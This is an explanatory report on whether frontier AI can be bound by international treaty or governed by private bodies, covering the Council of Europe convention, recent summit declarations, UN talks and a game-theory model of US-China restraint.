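# Can frontier AI be bound by international law, and can private bodies govern it instead?

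## What binding regulation means and who could impose it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary a year or two later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best-known developers. Politicians, lawyers and researchers disagree about who can make rules for this work. Some argue that only states acting together can control it, because a rule in one country does not bind developers elsewhere. Others argue that states will not agree on such rules, or could not make them work if they did, so other bodies will have to govern frontier AI instead.

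The first position has a strong form and a mild one. Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) calls an international prohibition "the only solution" to the danger from superintelligence, by which he means AI that is vastly more capable than humans and fully autonomous. Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban. In September 2026, twenty-two political leaders made a milder request when they signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China was among the signatories at the launch.

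The second position conflates two objections that need different evidence. One is about willingness. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no large AI power has a meaningful incentive to advance an arrangement that the other powers could accept. The other is about competence. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a single government regulator could do the job well even inside the United States. He expects that the companies it supervises and the professions AI threatens would lobby it, and that it would adopt new technology late. He also thinks Congress might underfund it, as he believes Congress has done with the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. He would give the work to private bodies that government authorises and oversees.

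### Compute and the small number of developers

Developers train a frontier system by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Compute is the computing work done to train a system or to run it afterwards. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would complete about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. A law or treaty can impose duties only above a stated amount of compute.

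Training also needs data and algorithms, but Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, considers compute the input that states can most easily control. Officials can count, track and withhold chips, and the supply chain behind them is exceptionally concentrated. Algorithms have none of these properties, and anyone can copy a finished model like any other software.

Compute on this scale is expensive, which helps to explain why companies have displaced universities at the leading edge. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman recounts that OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and adopted a "capped-profit" structure as the cost of training rose, so that it could raise money for compute and staff. He also cites Stanford University's count of significant machine-learning models, which shows that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens on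 the list. His later essay, *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), finds that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control compute, cloud services, model development and deployment.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes two of those jurisdictions, China and the United States, as far ahead of everyone else and says that together they outspend the rest of the world. It puts China's expected AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion and reported private investment in the United States at $110 billion. The American figure leaves out public money, so the gap between the two countries may be wider than it looks. Leicht notes that most frontier models come from the United States, which also controls a major part of the compute supply chain.

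This concentration makes regulation look practicable. A government can monitor a handful of large firms without a vast new inspectorate, which Ball gives as a reason to focus on the frontier. But he adds that this advantage is temporary for any particular capability. He estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year while chips get cheaper, so a capability that is expensive today costs about a tenth as much a year later. Rules for the leading firms therefore cover new capabilities when they first appear, but may miss them once smaller developers can afford them.

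### From treaty to company

A treaty is an agreement between states, and it normally creates duties only for states. Suppose the United States signs a treaty that requires anyone training an AI system above a set amount of compute to notify an international body first. By signing, the United States indicates that it intends to join, and it becomes obliged not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. The signature places no duty on companies, so Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, may continue training as before.

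The next step is ratification, by which a state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by it. An American president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have voted for it, and most multilateral treaties take effect only once an agreed number of states have ratified them. The United States then has a duty to the other parties, but Anthropic usually has none until Congress passes a statute that requires developers to give notice and penalizes those who do not. An agency also has to write the detailed rules, receive the notices and bring cases. American courts do apply some treaties directly, but one that creates regulatory duties and penalties would almost certainly need a statute. If Anthropic trained a large model in secret after the statute passed, it would break American law and answer to an American regulator. If Congress never passed the statute, the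 United States would be in breach of the treaty, but Anthropic would not be breaking the law by training the model in secret.

Baker accepts that a treaty could skip these steps and put duties directly on companies, though international law seldom does so. He expects that states would still carry the main responsibility for enforcing the rules and remedying breaches. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI follows the usual pattern and puts duties on the states that join. The distinction between states and companies appears even in documents without legal force. Chesterman points out that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed themselves to making their digital legislation comply with international law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

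A government that already holds a suitable power can act without a treaty or a new statute. According to Miotti, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, and the company had to disable both. No international body could have given that order. The Chinese government holds the equivalent power over companies in Shenzhen or Beijing, so an international regime without both the United States and China would fail to cover much of the AI it was meant to govern.

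### Binding, enforceable and soft

A rule is binding if its subjects have a legal obligation to follow it. It is enforceable if somebody can detect a violation and then stop or penalize it. In a well-run country, binding rules are usually enforceable because regulators and courts can act on violations, but binding rules between states often are not. The UN Charter, for example, is a binding treaty, and its Article 43 provides for agreements, to be negotiated "as soon as possible", that would put national forces at the Security Council's disposal. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that eight decades later, states have not concluded any such agreement.

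*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) observes that there is no structured way to judge whether the proposed AI agreements are enforceable, and offers one. Its starting principle is that a control regime must cover any capacity large enough to violate the agreement. Enforcers therefore have to keep anyone from acquiring the necessary resources outside the regime, find capacity that is already outside it, and prevent those inside from escaping it. Each task gets harder if the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, because more actors can then cheat. The paper's term for the level at which a policy stops working is the "enforcement breaking point", expressed in FLOP or a similar measure. A treaty could pass that point and still be legally binding.

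Soft law consists of declarations, codes and pledges that state expectations without creating legal duties. The leaders' call of September 2026 is an example. It asks companies for "mandatory" testing before they deploy a model, but does not legally require it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains that the call sets up no agency, technical thresholds or testing regime. Most international work on AI so far is also soft law.

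International rules can be worth pursuing even if their obligations are weak at first. Chesterman notes that human rights norms grew during the twentieth century partly because their promoters sought wide participation first and deep obligations later. Rules can also affect states that never accepted them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an organisation that would certify states' compliance with international standards and require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country that stayed out would have no duty to comply, but might do so to keep its customers.

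### Four senses of "feasible"

People who call an AI treaty feasible or infeasible may be talking about politics, law, technology or time.

Binding regulation is politically feasible if the governments whose consent matters would accept its terms. At present, the evidence mostly suggests they would not. Chatham House judges enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for both the United States and China. A day after the leaders published their call, President Trump pledged at the UN not to stifle the technology, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which advocates a treaty, accepts that the will for its full agreement does not yet exist and therefore proposes to begin with transparency and confidence-building. But political will is also the condition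 that can change fastest. Baker thinks a sudden jump in capabilities or a serious AI incident could change states' minds, and Chesterman goes further, arguing that major change in global institutions requires a crisis.

To be legally workable, a rule must define precisely whom and what it covers, and states must be able to implement it in domestic law. Government experts have met annually since 2017 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Chesterman attributes their slow progress in particular to disputes over what such a weapon is and what "meaningful human control" requires. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, report that discussions towards a binding instrument continue. Frontier AI is similarly hard to define. Developers alter their models almost weekly, which makes it difficult to apply a rule to "a model", and Ball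 points out that several thresholds failed to capture reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from additional training after the main training run. He would regulate the company instead of the model, because a company is easier to identify and lasts longer.

Technical verifiability is the ability of one party to check that another is keeping the agreement. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current treaty proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) grades the feasibility of such tools. "High" means that the paper identifies no major technological hurdle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year. "Low"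 can mean either that a tool is very hard to build or that it is politically intractable. The grades assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The paper calls this assumption very optimistic and expresses low confidence in most of its estimates.

Speed matters because AI keeps changing while countries negotiate. According to Baker, the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, came more than ten years after the first UN discussions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the cost of a given AI capability fell tenfold each year, as Ball roughly estimates, that capability would be a thousand times cheaper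 after three years of talks. Legislation has trouble keeping up too. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and after ChatGPT appeared, legislators had to fit generative AI into it in a hurry before it was adopted in 2024.

A claim about one of these does not settle the others. Those who think verification is technically possible with enough political will and those who see no such will can both be right. A crisis might persuade governments within weeks, but any check that relied on new chips would have to wait until those chips made up a significant share of the world's computing power. The issues can still affect each other. A government may refuse a treaty because it cannot verify the other side's conduct, but solving verification would leave its other reasons for refusing in place.

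### The range of governing arrangements

Ball defines governing as setting rules for how people use systems and resources, enforcing those rules, resolving disputes about them and holding violators to account. Different bodies can do different parts of this work, in four main arrangements.

- A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and they pass its duties on to companies through domestic law.
- National law binds companies within a state's jurisdiction. It can also affect foreign companies that want to sell there or need something the state controls.
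- A private regulator under statute is a non-governmental body that sets or checks standards with a legislature's authority. A regulatory market, in which government sets the outcomes and licenses competing private regulators to secure them, is one version.
- Self-regulation means that companies write and apply the rules for their own conduct, and can rewrite them.

Private governance means that bodies other than governments make rules, check compliance or impose sanctions. It includes both self-regulation and regulation by private bodies under statute. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a finer scheme with six kinds of commitment, which has separate categories for ethical codes, technical standards, and contracts and licences. These arrangements can also be combined. For example, a treaty might require each party to pass a statute, and the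 statute might leave inspection to private auditors.

The two private arrangements depend on the state to different degrees, which matters for the second position in the dispute. Under Ball's plan, a developer may choose whether to submit to a private regulator. A developer that does so and meets the regulator's standard is protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Only the state can grant that protection, and it also authorises and oversees the regulators. Ball argues against a central government agency, but the plan still needs government. Self-regulation comes closer to governing frontier AI without the state, but the companies remain subject to whatever powers a state decides to use.

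States have considerable powers over AI companies. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists fines, antitrust cases, control over chip supplies and access to state-run electricity grids. It also describes how companies can resist by lobbying, withholding technical information and threatening to move abroad. Whether a state uses its powers can depend on who holds office. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced models. Chesterman notes that the next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on advanced chips. The most extreme option is nationalisation. Britain ended the East India Company's rule in 1858 and transferred its territories and armies to the Crown. *Silicon Sovereigns* treats a similar takeover of the most powerful AI companies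 as conceivable, though no government has shown interest in one.

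## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Governments have drafted one binding treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which was not yet in force in late October 2026. The other international texts that touch on frontier AI are soft law. The table compares the main ones.

| Instrument | Who joined | What it asks for | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
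| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Joint work on identifying and understanding risks | No | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Protection of human rights, risk assessments, ways to challenge decisions | On its parties, once in force | A conference of the parties |
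| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | 61 countries at first, including China but not the United States | "Open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI | No | Nobody |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States | Voluntary measures on security, access and skills | No | Nobody |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission at launch | Testing, incident reports, study of a new institution | No | Nobody yet |
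| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states and ten companies at launch | Outside evaluation, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms | No | Independent experts would test models; nobody polices the pledges |
| Bridgetown call, November 2026 | Its hosts, the UN and Barbados | A risk-management framework within a year | No | "Independent and credible oversight", not yet designed |

### Summit declarations since 2023

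The first global AI summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. All 28 governments that attended signed its declaration, as did the EU. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* lists the United States and China among the signatories. The signatories agreed to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, while accepting that each country might regulate differently.

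The two powers split at the series' Paris summit in February 2025, where China endorsed the final declaration but the United States and Britain did not. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris : 61 pays, sans les États-Unis, s'accorde pour une IA* reports that the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, warned there that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

The United States signed again a year later in New Delhi, where the declaration relied on voluntary and non-binding initiatives. The day before the declaration came out, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). His government evidently saw no conflict between that position and the text it signed, so the signature is poor evidence that it would accept a treaty.

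### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In 2019 it began to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. It started drafting in 2022 and opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members took part in the drafting.

A framework convention sets general duties and procedures, and the parties can agree on detailed obligations later. The Council of Europe describes its framework convention on AI as essentially technology-neutral. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect principles such as privacy, equality and accountability throughout their lifecycle. They must also require repeated assessments of the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, followed by measures to prevent or reduce those risks. People must get enough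 information to challenge a decision that an AI system made or substantially shaped, and must be able to complain to an authority. The convention lets national authorities decide whether to ban or suspend particular uses.

If a ministry in a state that is party to the convention used an AI system to decide disability benefit claims, it would have to assess how errors might affect claimants' rights, document the system and give rejected claimants a way to contest the result. The convention has no compute threshold, so these duties would be the same for a small model as for a frontier model, and a developer could train the largest model in the world without taking on any special obligation.

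When a company acts on behalf of a public authority, the convention's principles and obligations apply to its work as they would to the authority's own. For all other private activity, a state must address the risks, but it can choose between applying those principles and obligations to companies and taking other measures that serve the convention's purpose. The declarations in the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, show both choices. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations to private actors, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". A company could therefore face different duties in two countries that both comply with the convention.

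The exclusions matter more for frontier AI. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely, and it excludes research and development unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of what a frontier developer does before releasing a model is research and development, which is the stage the strictest treaty proposals aim to control. The convention would mainly apply to a model once it was in use.

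These exclusions probably made agreement easier, though this cannot be tested. They let a government sign without opening its military programmes to review or choosing a single method of regulating companies. The resulting treaty imposes legal duties, which shows that states can agree on some binding AI rules. It is much weaker evidence that they could agree to limit the training of frontier systems, because the negotiators left most of that subject out.

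Supervision is also light. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will review how far each party has carried out the convention. It can make findings and recommendations and hold public hearings, but it cannot inspect a company or fine a state. States outside the Council of Europe that join the convention must help pay for this supervision, according to Council of Europe guidance.

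On 23 October 2026, the Dutch register listed 20 states and the EU as signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, and China has not signed. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from members. Once the convention has the ratifications it needs, it takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Even if all four had arrived in December 2026, it could not have bound anyone before April 2027.

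No EU country has signed in its own name, so the three ratifications will probably have to come from the 15 other members that have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

### Evidence and discussion at the UN

The UN itself has so far collected evidence on AI and included more countries in discussions about it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, on AI safety and the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The Dialogue first met in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI before, as Noroeste reported in *Guterres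 advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

Neither body can impose a rule, but they could make a treaty easier to negotiate. Governments that disagree about the size of a danger will struggle to agree on how much to give up to avoid it. The panel offers them a common account of the evidence, although they remain free to ignore it.

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain AI behaviours and uses, with robust means of enforcement. Their suggestions included bans on systems that copy themselves without human approval and on giving AI control of nuclear weapons. By late November 2026, governments had reached no such agreement. The EU's AI Act prohibits some practices, but it is the law of one bloc. Under the newest UN timetable,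 work on a framework with no legal force runs to November 2027, almost a year past the signatories' deadline.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models came from President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway. The version published by Finland's president lists 22 names for 20 states and the European Commission, because Stubb and Finland's prime minister both signed. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so support extended beyond Europe. The United States and China did not sign, and according to Hindustan Times, Britain and France were also missing from the original list.

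Two months later, support had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to a count by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, reported in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. This growth is unsurprising because the commitments are light. Governments are to develop common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, but UN members are asked only to "explore creating" a new international institution, which a government could do by attending a meeting. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed such calls in *Statement* (2026) but wanted practical solutions to follow because he considered the situation urgent.

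### The Paris Call

Both governments and companies signed the next text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which came out of a meeting of governments and developers that President Emmanuel Macron of France convened on 9 November 2026. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, and all of these states except France had already backed the September call. Ten companies and four non-governmental organisations also signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

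The text promises more than its predecessors did. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out the commitments. Developers of advanced models undertake to:

- publish what their systems can do, along with their limitations and known risks;
- let qualified independent experts evaluate them;
- build mechanisms that can interrupt a system's operation;
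- strengthen their internal oversight.

Governments, developers and researchers are to design a common framework for evaluations, covering cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. They would put the non-sensitive results in a public repository. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders.

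The consequences for a signatory that breaks its word are much less clear. The French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). If OpenAI refused to let outside experts evaluate a new model, it would be breaking a public promise, but the Paris Call would give no government a legal basis for compelling access. The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the organisers of the red lines campaign, complained that the text lacked a means of enforcement, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Macron has since proposed that states make acceptance of the principles a condition of access to their markets, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, a dispatch from the news agency dpa-AFX. A state would normally need domestic law to impose such a condition.

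The absences were similar to September's. The American treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but their governments were not among the first signatories. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google and Meta had, however, accepted a voluntary accord at the White House in September, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. More governments had joined the Paris Call by 23 November. Gill counted 17 states and ten developers, while Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

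### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. At the summit, Guterres asked member states for a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He wants the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries would also get help putting these into practice.

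Gill explained before the summit that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Many countries have little in place to start from. Citing the *World Development Report 2026*, Gill said that high-income countries had 500 incident response teams and low-income countries had six. For a government without the staff to test a model or respond to a major cyberattack, common methods and outside help may be more useful in the short run than a treaty it could not implement.

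The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the closing statement as a political appeal from the hosts and reports finding no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges to a fund that would help countries develop AI capacity, but the statement names no donors. His term ends in December 2026, so most of the year he asked for will fall under his successor.

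Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted something firmer. She said that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in her country, and that her government should be able to shut off a model in an emergency. She would make the shut-off a condition of purchase. Setting that condition would not require agreement from the United States or China, but a market as small as Barbados has little leverage over a seller.

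### How one state can block binding terms

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, ended in Geneva two days before Bridgetown. The outcome shows how much the rules of a negotiation can matter. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as booby traps and certain lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

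Suppose the chair proposes negotiations on a legally binding agreement, and 127 of the 128 parties accept but the last objects to the words "legally binding". The chair can delete the words, find a vaguer phrase or close the meeting without a decision. Most supporters would rather continue the talks than leave without a decision, so they accept the vaguer phrase. The objector has changed the result without persuading anybody, and the final text goes no further than the most reluctant government will accept.

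At UN talks on AI "killer robots" in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules. The countries at the talks instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The text leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. The Swiss chair called the agreement a concrete result, but campaigners described it as a two-year delay.

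Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) says discussions under this convention began in 2014 and accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the Swiss delegation at the 2021 review conference regretted that some countries were abusing the rule.

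States can avoid a veto by choosing another forum, such as the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. But Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that even this resolution provided only for informal consultations, because a small number of states, notably the United States, strongly opposed a mandate to negotiate.

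A majority of states can write a treaty, but they cannot make the objectors ratify it. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would not cover many of the most advanced programmes, although campaigners hope it would put pressure on those powers, as they believe the ban on anti-personnel mines did. Negotiators of a treaty on frontier AI would face the same choice between consensus and majority voting. The United States or China could weaken the terms under consensus, while under majority voting either could stay out, leaving much of the world's frontier development outside the treaty.

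### Steps towards a treaty, or a substitute for one

Experts disagree about how much the commitments made at the New Delhi summit matter. After the summit, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called them "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build binding obligations on them. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed them as "another round of generic voluntary promises". Free Malaysia Today quotes both. Kak saw the broad support as a warning, because a text that the United States would sign probably contained nothing the AI industry disliked.

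Changes in the texts give Russell's reading some support. At Bletchley, governments agreed to study risks together. Three years later, several leading companies promised in Paris to accept outside evaluation and report serious incidents. If governments and developers agree on a method of testing, the drafters of a later treaty could refer to that method instead of inventing one. Political interest has also risen. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the UN's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017.

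A non-binding agreement can also take the place of a binding one. A government under public pressure can point to the pledge it has signed, and the pressure may ease before anyone has accepted a binding duty. The deadlines for autonomous weapons fit this less hopeful account. Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding treaty by 2026, but they gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord that might not be binding. After that decision, the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states were content to keep talking.

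Both accounts predict many voluntary texts in the early years, so counting declarations won't show which is right. Better evidence would be a UN mandate to negotiate binding rules, or an American or Chinese signature on an international text that lets outsiders test frontier models. Neither had happened by the Bridgetown summit. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, which commits them to very little.

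For the United States and China, the voluntary texts look more like a substitute for binding law. The middle powers have shown more interest in common rules, but they too have been slow to accept legal duties. Fifteen Council of Europe members have signed the AI convention, but more than two years after it opened for signature, none of them had ratified it. Ratification often has to wait for domestic legislation, which explains part of the delay, but neither Washington nor Beijing can stop these countries from ratifying.

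## Whether the United States and China have reason to accept limits

Sceptics expect the United States and China to refuse any meaningful limit on frontier AI, usually because they think each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. A simple game-theory model shows when that is true.

### The race as a two-player game

Suppose each country can either restrain its developers by keeping them below an agreed limit or race to build the most capable systems. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, rank the outcomes with numbers called payoffs. Here each country gets 3 if both restrain and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains a lead and gets 4, while the other falls behind and gets 1. The American payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

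| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 3 points by doing the same and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. Racing is one point better in both cases, and China's payoffs are the same. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone do not solve it, because a country that trusted its rival's promise would get its best result by breaking its own.

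The table leaves out the danger that most worries supporters of a treaty. Suppose that if either country races, there is a probability p of a disaster, such as humans losing control of an AI system, in which each country loses 10 points regardless of who caused it. Every outcome except mutual restraint is then worth 10p less on average. Cheating on a restrained rival is worth 4 − 10p, while mutual restraint is still worth 3, so cheating stops being worthwhile once p exceeds 0.1.

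At p = 0.2, for example, a country that races alone gets 2, its restrained rival gets −1, and both get 0 if both race. The United States now does best to hold back if China holds back. But if China races, the United States gets −1 by holding back and 0 by racing, so it races too. Mutual racing remains stable however large p becomes, because one country's restraint does not remove a danger that the other is already creating. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to hold back.

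The greater the danger, the less the United States needs to trust China to restrain itself. If the United States believes that China will do so with probability q, restraint is the better choice when pq exceeds 0.1. At p = 0.2, the United States must think Chinese restraint more likely than not, but at p = 0.5, any chance above one in five is enough.

Detection can support an agreement even between governments that see no danger. Suppose p is again 0 and each side has a probability d of catching the other cheating early enough to resume racing before the cheater gains a lead. A cheater gets 2 if caught and 4 if not, so cheating yields 4(1 − d) + 2d, or 4 − 2d, on average. When d exceeds 0.5, this is less than the 3 that each side gets if both comply.

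Danger (p) and the detection rate (d) also combine to sustain mutual restraint, which holds when 10p + 2d is greater than 1. If p is 0.05, a detection rate above 25% is enough. But unless detection is certain, a country that expects its rival to cheat still does better by racing, so an agreement does not start if neither side expects the other to keep it.

These thresholds follow from the payoffs and are not estimates of real probabilities. In this model, racing stops being the best response to restraint when the shared danger is large enough or cheating is likely enough to be caught.

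### What the game leaves out

The two countries are not equally placed. Suppose the United States expects to win an open race and values it at 3.5 instead of 2. If the race poses no danger, the United States prefers it to mutual restraint. Detecting cheating wouldn't change that preference, because the penalty for cheating is a return to the race it prefers. A leader in this position has reason to want limits only if it sees some danger or fears losing its lead.

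Falling behind may also be much worse than the table assumes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the American diplomacy with China on AI, said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He made a similar point in June, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). If the payoff for falling behind is −8 instead of 1, then at p = 0.2 the United States must be about 91% confident of Chinese restraint, up from 50%, so a government can accept that the danger is real and still refuse to go first.

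A third developer could undo an agreement between the United States and China. If it raced while both countries held back, they would face the danger anyway, and each would again gain by racing. They would have to bring the third developer into the agreement or stop it from racing.

The two governments may also disagree about p. If Washington puts it at 0.2 and Beijing at 0.05, Beijing still gains by cheating unless detection deters it. Washington would expect this and race too. For limits to hold, each government has to see the danger and believe that the other sees it. Talks about evidence and testing can therefore be useful even if they set no limits.

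The game may be too pessimistic because it assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each racer added its own probability p of disaster, a country would score about 2 − 20p when both raced, and 1 − 10p when it held back and its rival raced. Above p = 0.1, it would then do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

### What the two governments put in writing

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in May 2024 but reached no major substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. They held no further official dialogue for two years. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should talk again, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

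The two sides wanted different things from the talks. Quartz (2026) reports that Bessent hoped to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while China sought technical engagement rather than political talks. Rivals can easily share the aim of keeping models from terrorists or criminals, because it limits third parties rather than either country's own developers. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI in September alongside their trade consultations. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

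Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September produced the year's clearest agreement on AI. The two governments established a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's published account. The two match closely, but the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November", while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives "in November". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but reported that analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

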